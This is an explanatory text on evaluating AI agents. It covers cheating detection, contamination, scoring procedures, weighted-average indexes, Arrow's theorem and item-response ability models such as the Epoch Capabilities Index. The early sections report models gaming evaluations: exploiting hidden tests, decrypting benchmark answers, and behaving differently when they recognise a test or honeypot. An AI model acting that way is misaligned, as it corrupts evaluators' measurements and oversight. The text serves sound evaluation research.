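Agents now take shortcuts often enough to make some results unusable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run in the same basic scaffold. In some runs the model uncovered information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

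METR normally counts such runs as failures, which put Sol's 50% time horizon at about 11.3 hours, according to R&D World. Counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

Each rule has a weakness. Counting a shortcut as a failure assumes that the agent could not have done the task honestly, although it may not have tried. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. In this case, leaving out the runs removed data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. When an evaluator can repair the fault and rerun the task, that is better than any of these rules. METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold influence how often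 models cheat, so two laboratories may find different cheating rates for the same model.

### Contamination and private tasks

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. A related problem is that agents with web access can find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes both accidental and deliberate cases. In BrowseComp, agents search the web for obscure facts. The answers have leaked into papers, blog posts and discussions of code, where an agent may come across them in an ordinary search. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and then decrypted the answers.

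Deleting the leaked pages is impractical, so evaluators increasingly keep their tasks private. In version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, 60% of the weight goes to evaluations with private tasks or withheld answers. Whoever hosts a model can still see every task an evaluator sends it, so when METR tests open models on its private tasks, it uses only hosts that agree to keep no data.

Outsiders cannot check private tasks for faults. Researchers found many of the faults in τ-bench and SWE-bench by reading published tasks and graders. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing both the tasks and the software, with measures against contamination. A compromise is to publish a sample that matches the private set in difficulty, as Artificial Analysis did for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. If a new model does much better on the public sample than on the private set, contamination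 is a likely reason.

Keeping tasks private does not stop an agent from exploiting a bug in the environment, so evaluators still need to read the logs.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In a note from November 2026, summarised on METR's website, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests. They often identified the environment as fake or the task as a honeypot, a trap that offers a chance to misbehave.

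Evaluators building an aggregate score might use a honeypot to estimate how often a model cheats, and assume the same rate elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in one honeypot. When the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. But Fable 5.2 still exploited flaws in an ordinary task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a suite of command-line work. The findings come from a few days' work on very few environments, and the author calls them very tentative.

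*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with their decisions in comparable situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted results in opposite directions.

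The two studies seem to disagree about whether telling a model about a test changes its behaviour, but they used different models and tasks, and the line that peralice added also hinted at the test's purpose by mentioning agents' behaviour. Either way, a low rate of cheating in a honeypot does not show that a model's successes on a coding suite are real, so evaluators have to check the runs that produced the score.

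### A procedure for checking

METR flags suspicious runs both automatically, with language models and searches for keywords, and by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs themselves could in theory finish in about a day. Combined with the checklist and the lessons from HAL, METR's practice suggests this procedure:

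1. Before testing any agents, run the grader on a correct solution, which should pass, and on an agent that does nothing, which should fail.
2. Write down what counts as a shortcut and how to score it, so that nobody chooses the rule after seeing which agent it helps.
3. Run a pilot and look for odd patterns. If agents fail easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they pass only hard ones, there may be a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues found a second fault in CVE-Bench because agents kept passing one kind of attack, and success rates fell by 10% after the repair.
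4. After the full run, flag suspicious successes automatically, and also flag failures that involved crashes, missing files or exhausted budgets.
5. Have at least two people review each flagged run, along with a random sample of the others.
6. Rescore the runs by the rule set in advance, repair faulty tasks and repeat them for every agent, and publish the score before and after the corrections.
7. Compare results on public tasks with results on private tasks of similar difficulty.

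The random sample in step 5 is easy to neglect. Reviewing only flagged runs shows how many of the flags were right, but not how many shortcuts the software missed. If an agent has 100 unflagged successes and reviewers read 30 of them and find nothing wrong, up to about 10 of the 100 could still be false, at 95% confidence.

A few false successes can change a ranking. In the following invented example, two agents attempt 200 tasks in four skill groups. Agent B gets credit for three cybersecurity tasks that it passed by using a shortcut.

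| | Tasks | Agent A | Agent B, real successes | Agent B, recorded successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| Web research | 50 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Office work | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cybersecurity | 10 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| **Micro-average** | | 54.5% | 53% | 54.5% |
| **Macro-average** | | 50% | 49% | 56.5% |

The three false successes make up only 1.5% of Agent B's runs. They raise its micro-average by 1.5 points, enough to draw level with Agent A. They raise its macro-average by 7.5 points, so an agent that is really one point behind appears to be 6.5 points ahead. In general, *f* false successes in a group of *n* tasks raise a macro-average over *G* groups by

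$$\frac{f}{G \times n}$$

In this example, one false success in cybersecurity adds 2.5 points, while one in coding adds 0.25. Reviewers who cannot read every successful run should therefore start with the smallest groups.

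## Combining scores by weighted average

After checking the runs, an evaluator has a table with each agent's score on each skill group. A weighted average turns an agent's row into one number:

$$S = \sum_g w_g s_g$$

Here *s* is the agent's score on group *g*, *w* is the group's weight, and the weights add up to 1. A micro-average weights groups by their share of the tasks, while a macro-average weights them equally. The choice can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example:

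| | Coding (100 tasks) | Research (20 tasks) | Micro-average | Macro-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 solved | 4 solved | 70% | 50% |
| Agent B | 60 solved | 12 solved | 60% | 60% |

Agent A leads by 10 points under the micro-average, which gives coding five sixths of the weight, but agent B leads by 10 under equal weights. They tie when coding has two thirds of the weight, so to rank them an evaluator only has to decide whether coding matters more than twice as much as research.

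A micro-average is defensible when the mix of tasks matches the mix of work, for example when a company draws 120 tasks at random from its own records. A macro-average makes more sense when the number of tasks in each group reflects how easy they were to collect. But a macro-average depends on how the evaluator divides the tasks into groups. If someone split coding into debugging and new features, and each agent scored the same on both, coding would get two-thirds of the weight and the agents would tie. A macro-average also magnifies mistakes in small groups, as it did with the three false successes in cybersecurity in the earlier example.

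### Putting scores on a common scale

Pass rates all run from 0% to 100%, but some tasks produce an error rate, a speed or a number of points. Before averaging such results, evaluators can normalise them against a baseline:

$$s = \frac{x - b}{t - b}$$

The raw result is *x*, the baseline is *b*, and *t* is a reference result for excellent work. Suppose the starting program has an error of 0.30 (*b*), the best human entry has 0.10 (*t*), and the agent reduces the error to 0.15 (*x*). The agent has closed 0.15 of the 0.20 gap between the baseline and the reference, so its normalised score is 75%.

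In an early official example, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes, tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. In the American part of the test, agents tried to improve the quality or speed of machine-learning models. A score of 0% matched the baseline, which was either the program supplied with the task or a very simple predictor. A score of 100% matched the best human result on a public leaderboard or, where there was none, the highest possible value. The US institute raised scores below 0% to 0%, lowered scores above 100% to 100%, and gave 0% to agents that submitted nothing.

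Over ten attempts per task, o1 averaged 48%, compared with 49% for the best of four other models. When the institute counted only the best attempt on each task, o1 came first with 81%. (The document describes nine tasks, but its averages match the eight for which it lists results.)

Limiting scores to this range keeps one extreme result from dominating the average, as very high scores on a few games could in the Atari averages, but it also hides progress beyond the best human. The reference points also affect the weights. A top score set among thousands of strong entrants will be harder to approach than one set among a dozen, and the same improvement will add less to the average.

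### Means, medians and ranks

The o1 test shows how much the averaging rule can matter, because three of its models had almost the same mean. Several alternatives to the mean are in common use:

- A trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest scores before averaging.
- A median is the middle score, or the mean of the middle two.
- A geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores.
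- An average rank is the mean of an agent's positions on the separate tasks.

Applying these rules to the eight published task scores gives the following results:

| Rule | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 47.7% | 48.6% | **48.7%** |
| Trimmed mean, without the best and worst task | 46.4% | **52.5%** | 50.4% |
| Median | 46.6% | 54.6% | **56.2%** |
| Geometric mean | **46.7%** | 42.9% | 44.0% |
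| Average rank among all five models (lower is better) | 2.63 | 2.25 | **1.88** |

Each of the three ranks first under at least one rule. Much of the disagreement comes from a single task, making a language model generate text faster, on which o1 scored 41%, o1-preview 14% and Sonnet 9%. That 9% sharply lowers Sonnet's geometric mean, while the trimmed mean leaves it out. The differences between the plain means are far smaller than their standard errors of 4 to 7 points, so the test gives no good reason to prefer any of the three.

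Trimmed means and medians are defensible when extreme scores probably come from faults, such as a broken grader. They are a poor choice for combining scores across skills, because they discount an agent's lowest score, which may be the weakness a buyer most needs to know about.

The geometric mean suits ratios such as speed-ups. If an agent makes one program twice as fast and another half as fast, the arithmetic mean is 1.25, which looks like an overall gain, while the geometric mean is 1. It also suits jobs in which strength in one skill can't make up for weakness in another. An agent with 90% in coding and 10% in research gets a geometric mean of 30%, compared with 50% for an agent that scores 50% in both. However, a single zero reduces the score to zero, and an improvement from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%. The geometric mean therefore depends largely on luck when agents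 pass only a task or two in one of the suites.

Average rank is defensible when scores have no common scale and only their order is meaningful. It ignores margins, so o1's lead of 27 points on the speed task counted the same as its lead of 5 points on classifying film reviews. Many leaderboards use a similar measure, the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each task, averaged over tasks. When there are no ties, the two methods rank models identically.

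### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, released on October 27, 2026, is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories. Each category has 25% of the weight. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the details:

| Category | Evaluation | Tasks or questions | Weight | Tools | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
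| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 | 15% | Yes | Elo rating of business documents |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 5% | Yes | Share of objectives completed; zero if the agent breaks a safety rule |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 100 | 5% | No | Meeting every criterion |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 15% | Yes | Tests and a rubric; zero if any essential check fails |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% | Yes | Passing the tests |
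| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 15% | Yes | Passing the tests |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 10% | Yes | Correct answer |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 | 15% | No | Accuracy (10%) and not inventing answers (5%) |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 10% | No | Correct answer |

Six of the nine evaluations let models use tools, and together they account for 70% of the weight. The index is therefore mostly a test of agents, but an agent's score also depends on how well its model answers questions without tools.

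The weights do not depend on the number of tasks in each suite. If Artificial Analysis weighted all 5,156 tasks and questions equally, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond would together have 78% of the weight. Under the actual weights, one CritPt question is worth a quarter of an index point, fifty times as much as one AA-Omniscience question.

Mistral Large 4's results are an example of the final step. Raschka's online gallery of model architectures lists its index scores by category as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. Their mean is 26, which matches the model's official total but doesn't show that its best category score is about three times its worst.

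Even when all scores are percentages, a point can mean different things in different suites. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit, while GDP.pdf requires a perfect answer. When Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra on AutomationBench-AA in September, the model scored 68.5% with partial credit but completed every objective in only 41.6% of the workflows. At a weight of 5%, counting only the fully completed workflows would lower the model's total by 1.3 points.

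### How an Elo rating enters the average

AA-Briefcase tests agents on simulated business projects that last several weeks, for which they write spreadsheets, presentations and memos. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, the rating combines the share of rubric checks an agent passes with two comparisons of the agent's documents with another model's, one for the quality of the analysis and one for presentation.

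The result is an Elo rating, a scale invented for chess players, on which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. On the standard scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Elo ratings have no natural zero or maximum, so they need converting before they can join a weighted average. Raschka gives the formula, which Artificial Analysis had also printed beside an Elo-rated evaluation in an earlier version of the index:

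$$s = \frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000}$$

Results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. Claude Opus 5.5, the leading model when version 5 came out, has a rating of 1796, which converts to 0.648. At a weight of 15%, this adds 9.7 points to the model's total. A gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index, as much as a gain of 5 percentage points on FrontierCode.

The 2000 in the formula affects the result as much as the 15% does. If the scale ran from 1000 to 2000 instead of from 500 to 2500, every Elo point would count double, even though the published weight would still be 15%. An Elo rating also depends on a model's opponents, so it can change as new models join. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes the rating it uses in a model's official total, and the rating on its website may later differ from the frozen one.

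### Recalculating a total from its parts

At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57. Artificial Analysis published both models' results on four evaluations that together have half the weight:

| Evaluation | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Points | GPT-6 Astra | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 6.9 | 42% | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 8.9 | 63% | 9.5 |
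| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61% | 6.1 | 72% | 7.2 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 6.8 | 64% | 6.4 |
| **Total** | **50%** | | **28.7** | | **29.4** |

These four evaluations contribute about 28.7 of Opus's 58 points. Astra is slightly ahead on them, so Opus's overall lead comes from the other five.

If Artificial Analysis dropped HLE-Diamond and gave its 10% weight to CritPt, Opus would lose 6.8 points and gain 6.1, for a total of 57.3. Astra would lose 6.4 and gain 7.2, and would take first place with 57.8. In general, moving a share of the weight from one evaluation to another changes the gap between two models by that share, multiplied by the difference between their gaps on the two evaluations. Astra is 11 points ahead on CritPt and 4 behind on HLE-Diamond, so the overall gap shifts in its favor by 10% of 15, or 1.5 points. Moving about 7% of the weight would produce a tie.

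The reversal is plausible but not certain. Both published totals are rounded, so the real gap could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 2 points, and Opus would still lead after the change if the gap were above about 1.5. Astra's CritPt score comes from a run at high effort, while the others come from runs at maximum effort. Opus would also stay ahead if Astra's score at maximum effort were below 67%. Either way, a one-point lead is too small to show that one model is better for someone whose priorities differ even slightly from the index's weights. The order has since changed, and by mid-November Artificial Analysis ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra second.

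Anyone who publishes a weighted average can run the same test on every pair of leading agents. *Position* (2026) suggests also checking a claim to first place against the agent's win rate across tasks and a "breakdown point", which may be low when the lead depends on a few tasks. However, a leader can have a low win rate either because it is weak or because the tasks require conflicting strengths, and a low breakdown point can also be a sign of a varied benchmark.

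A component's influence on the ranking depends on how widely its scores are spread, as well as on its weight. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the best model scores 63% and most open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, score below 10%. With a weight of 15%, the evaluation can separate two models by 8 index points. If every model scored between 60% and 65%, the same weight could separate them by less than one point. Tasks that give every agent the same score narrow a suite's spread. Shi and colleagues found that 731 of their 6,627 tasks gave the same score to all 16 combinations of model and scaffold.

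Dividing each suite's scores by their standard deviation would give the suites equal spread. But an agent's score would then depend on which other agents the evaluator had tested, which would make comparisons over time harder.

### What changes when the index changes

New versions of an index change the evaluations as well as the weights, and the effect can be larger than the difference between leading models. On September 3, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) described GPT-6 Astra's performance on the index as similar to its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra led Sol by 4 points in version 4.2, released the next day, and by 6 points in version 4.3, released on September 7.

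Neither model had changed in those few days, and version 4.3 had replaced evaluations that carried only 15% of the weight. One of them, Terminal-Bench, moved to a harder edition. Artificial Analysis measured 59.1% for Astra and 39.9% for Sol on the new edition, a difference that accounts for 1.9 of the 6 points.

The move to version 5 had a larger effect on open-weight models. According to Artificial Analysis, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the leader by 3 points in version 4.3 and by 12 in version 5. Its developer had not yet released the weights. The new Terminal-Bench-Science accounts for 3.8 points of Kimi's current gap to Opus 5.5, and HLE-Diamond, a revised version of an older test, accounts for another 3.1. But Kimi had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%.

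Open-weight models seem to fall behind suddenly when the published totals are plotted over time, probably because version 5 added tests of scientific work in a terminal, where they were already weak. The version 5 tests may also be harder to prepare for, since more of them are private. Raschka's gallery therefore lists the two versions' totals separately. When a result is missing, it marks the whole category as unavailable, because averaging the remaining results would raise a model's score if the missing test was a hard one.

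### What Arrow's theorem rules out

If every set of weights is open to dispute, it is tempting to give up on scores and let the tasks vote. Each task would rank the agents, and a voting rule would combine the rankings. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule can have a few properties that most people would want. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate his theorem with tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three of each, no rule that uses only the rankings can meet all four of these conditions:

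1. No single task always determines the overall ranking.
2. If every task ranks X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
3. The overall order of X and Y depends only on how the tasks order X and Y, so adding or removing other models cannot affect it.
4. The rule produces an overall ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.

Mean win rate fails the third condition. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, three models compete on nine tasks, and then a fourth, W, joins:

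| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order after W joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

Before W is added, X and Y each win 10 comparisons and Z wins 7, so X and Y tie. Adding W doesn't change how any task orders X, Y and Z. But Y beats W on all nine tasks and X beats it on only six, so Y now has 19 wins and X has 16. (The paper counts 17 for X, but its rankings give 16.) Y now ranks first alone because of a model that has no bearing on whether X or Y is better.

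The same thing happens with real results. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked language models on accuracy, speed and answer length for each of the 57 subjects in the MMLU exam, then averaged the ranks. In world history, adding Llama 2 to the comparison moved Claude 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it. They found such reversals in 44 subjects.

Deciding each pair of models by majority vote meets the third condition but can lead to a circle, which can't be turned into a ranking. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues searched over different sets of three measures and found circles in 51 subjects.

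Rankings can sometimes be combined despite Arrow's theorem, because its fourth condition requires the rule to handle every conceivable set of rankings, and real ones are often more orderly. Majority voting works, for example, if the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that Gordienko and colleagues examined. An evaluator can check for such an arrangement before choosing a voting rule.

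### What averaging avoids and what it assumes

The theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, so it does not cover averages of scores. If the tasks and weights are fixed and agent X scores 58 points and agent Y scores 57, adding a new agent cannot change either total. A new agent can change the totals when a component depends on the other agents, as an Elo rating does, or when an evaluator normalises scores against the best agent tested so far.

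Anyone who averages scores has to assume that points on different tasks are comparable. In the Artificial Analysis index, a percentage point on CritPt offsets a percentage point on HLE-Diamond because the two have equal weights. The results don't show that those points represent equal amounts of ability or are equally hard to gain. Zhang and Hardt point out that an average rewards progress on easy tasks more than progress on hard ones, since points on easy tasks come faster. Weights based on a purpose, such as an accounting firm's actual mix of work, at least give a reason for how much each task's points count.

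Zhang and Hardt also tested how much averages depend on weights in practice. They simulated replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. On average, this moves every model's score towards the level of guessing by the same proportion, so the models stay in the same order but the gaps between them shrink. This affects the overall ranking in the same way as giving the task less weight. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they searched for the pattern of replacements that disturbed the overall ranking most, and called the size of that disturbance the benchmark's sensitivity. They compared sensitivity with diversity, which is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and 1 when the rankings are as different as random ones.

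The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96. SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst pattern reversed the order of 12% of model pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst pattern reversed 54%. Even when Zhang and Hardt replaced no more than half of any task's answers, which at most halves its weight, one of the leaderboard's 100 models moved about 45 places.

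For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, they ranked the top fifth of the models and then added others chosen to change that ranking. In more than half of these benchmarks, at least one model moved by at least half the length of the ranking. The correlation with diversity was weaker, at 0.61.

This trade-off is an observed pattern, not a proven result like Arrow's theorem. Part of the pattern is unavoidable, because if all tasks give the same ranking, no choice of weights can change it. The figures also describe the worst case that a deliberate search could find, and sensible weights would usually produce much smaller changes. But the result matters for agents, since the usual reason for testing several skills is that an agent may be good at one and bad at another. The more useful the separate scores are, the more the overall ranking depends on the weights. When small changes in the weights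 reorder the leaders, the evaluator should publish the group scores and describe the leaders as tied.

Averages and win rates also differ in how easily a developer can cheat. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it in first place. They assumed that the training would make the model the best on those tasks and not affect the rest. The typical model among 4,507 on BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 24 reasoning tasks, would need training on 13 tasks if the leaderboard used the mean, 12 if it used the median and 22 if it used the mean win rate.

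Win rates are harder to rig because a huge lead on one task counts no more than a narrow one, so a developer can't use a few perfect scores to offset losses on other tasks. But a developer can still enter extra models of its own and change the order of the others, as adding W did for X and Y. A leaderboard that uses win rates therefore needs a fixed set of comparison models as well as private tasks.

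## Combining scores with a latent-ability model

A weighted average can rank agents only if they all have scores on the same suites, and that rarely happens over several years. Suites saturate, evaluators replace them, and few people run old models on the new ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions of the Intelligence Index between January and November 2026. None of version 5's nine evaluations appeared in the same form in version 4.0. The website Globaia had used the index to chart progress since 2023, but switched to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in November because only the newest models had scores on version 5.

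The ECI uses a statistical model to infer each AI model's latent ability, which cannot be observed directly, from the pattern of results. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

### Linking suites through shared models

The simplest version, the Rasch model, uses the same formula as Zhou and colleagues' demand levels, so the probability of success depends only on ability minus difficulty. But it estimates the difficulty from the results, along with the ability, instead of taking it from a rubric. In this invented example, only model B has taken both suites:

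| | Easy suite | Hard suite | Average of available scores | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | Not run | 73% | 1 |
| Model B | 88% | 27% | 57.5% | 2 |
| Model C | Not run | 50% | 50% | 3 |

Suppose the easy suite has a difficulty of 0. Model A's 73% then corresponds to an ability of 1, and B's 88% to an ability of 2. B scores 27% on the hard suite, so that suite's difficulty must be 3, one unit above B's ability. C scores 50% on it, so C's ability is also 3. Ranking the models by ability reverses their order by average score. We can also use the abilities and difficulties to predict the missing scores, which are 12% for A on the hard suite and 95% for C on the easy one.

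The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. If B had seen some of the easy suite's answers in training and scored 95% on it, B's estimated ability would be 3, and the estimates for the hard suite's difficulty and C's ability would both be 4. C's estimated ability would rise by one unit because of B's contamination on a suite that C never took. Real tables have many models in B's position, which reduces the effect of any one faulty score.

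The Rasch model adds little when every language model takes the same test. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, found that its ability estimates ranked language models exactly as their average scores did. It is more useful when evaluators want to give each model fewer questions. In adaptive testing, a program picks the questions that will be most informative about the model taking the test, usually ones near the limit of its ability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that about ten well-chosen questions were enough for several of them, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. Agent tasks cost much more to run than questions, so the savings could be larger, but evaluators first need results from many agents to estimate how hard each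 task is.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, and adds a slope for each one:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If the questions are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most.

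Epoch AI illustrates the formula with WeirdML, in which models solve unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

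For a model with an ability of 140, α(*C* − *D*) on WeirdML is 0.08 × (140 − 145.4), or −0.43, which gives a predicted score of 39%. If the model's ability rises to 150, its predicted score rises by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. A plain average would count the ARC-AGI gain more than twice as much, but under the formula both gains reflect the same 10-point rise in ability.

### The Bayesian version of 2026

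The index originally gave a single best estimate for each ability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a version with better-justified uncertainty estimates. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible different values are before the scores are considered. It then gives each combination of abilities, difficulties and slopes a probability that depends on the prior and on how well the combination explains the scores.

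To do this, the analysis needs a rule for how far a real score is likely to fall from the expected score μ. The ECI uses a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} \sim \text{Beta}\big(\mu k,\ (1-\mu)k\big), \qquad k = \frac{1 - 4\sigma^2}{4\sigma^2}$$

Here σ is the benchmark's noise, the standard deviation of scores when the expected score is 50%. At other expected scores, the standard deviation is 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)). If σ is 0.1, *k* is 24. A model at 150 then has an expected score of 72% on ARC-AGI, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. A beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first changes scores of 0 to 0.001 and scores of 1 to 0.999.

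This rule automatically reduces the influence of saturated benchmarks. The noise shrinks as scores approach 100%, but the curve flattens faster, so each score gives less information about ability. With the same slope and noise, a score near 50% determines a model's ability to within about 2 ECI points (one standard deviation), a score near 95% to within about 4, and a score near 99% only to within about 10. An evaluator using a weighted average would have to notice the saturation and remove the benchmark by hand.

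The priors for ability and difficulty are flat from −50 to 50 on an internal scale. The priors for slope and noise are hierarchical, meaning that how much these values usually vary is estimated from all the benchmarks together. If a benchmark has only a few results, its slope and noise estimates are therefore pulled towards typical values. The analysis does not use the models' release dates, developers or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

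The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore requires the difficulties to sum to 0 and the slopes to have a geometric mean of 1. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. These two values are arbitrary, and choosing them does not settle whether equal distances on the scale represent equal amounts of capability.

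A model qualifies only if at least four of its normalised scores are between 0.1 and 0.9. If it qualifies, all its scores count. A strong new model with ten scores would not qualify if seven of them were above 0.9, because the other three would be too few to estimate the limit of its ability.

The analysis produces thousands of plausible sets of values, called draws. A model's ECI is its mean over the draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the interval is 155 to 161, there is a 90% probability that the model's ability lies in that range, given the scores and the assumptions. The interval accounts for noisy and missing results, but not for the possibility that the formula is wrong or that a model trained on the answers. The two anchor models have no interval because every other model is measured relative to them.

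An evaluator can compare two models by calculating the share of draws in which one is ahead. This is better than checking whether their intervals overlap, because it accounts for errors the models share. If a benchmark that both models took is harder than estimated, both ability estimates are too low, and the error largely cancels in the difference between them.

### The earlier method and its tests

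The ECI grew out of work by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used the same formula but fitted it by least squares, choosing values that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The data included 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

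The scale was fixed with a benchmark instead of two models: WinoGrande, an older set of language questions, was given a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The error bars showed how far an ability could move before the fit became 5% worse. Unlike the newer credible intervals, they did not correspond to any stated probability.

The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended this trend to predict an ability of about 4.4 by October 2028. To test this kind of forecast, they fitted a line to models released before September 2024 and compared it with models released over the following year. The line was slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen a difficult cutoff, just before developers introduced models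 trained to reason at length. The small error is encouraging, but this was a single test over one year, and the forecast covers three years.

They also tested how quickly the method would detect a sudden speed-up in AI progress, which some people expect if AI begins to automate AI research. They generated artificial benchmark scores in which the rate of progress doubled at a known date, then looked for a bend in the estimated trend. With moderate noise, the method found the bend within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

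The method also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues generated scores with no speed-up, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If a real doubling had a 20% chance of occurring and the method always detected it, an alarm would be correct only about 40% of the time. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

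On real data, the trend steepened around April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase was just short of the doubling set as the alarm threshold. The change came several months before the first reasoning models, so those models cannot fully explain it.

### Four abilities instead of one

A single ability score cannot show where a model is stronger or weaker. In data that Epoch AI published with an early version of the index, GPT-5 nano at medium effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a large reasoning budget both had an ECI of 139.2. On practice papers for a mathematics competition, GPT-5 nano scored 74% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58%. Ho and colleagues found the reverse in coding, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula still explained 81% of the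 variation in scores on average, so these differences are exceptions to a strong general pattern.

The problem is worse when people are placed on the same scale as models. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on the science questions of GPQA, while many models do the opposite. A single ability score can't rank people above these models on ARC-AGI and below them on GPQA.

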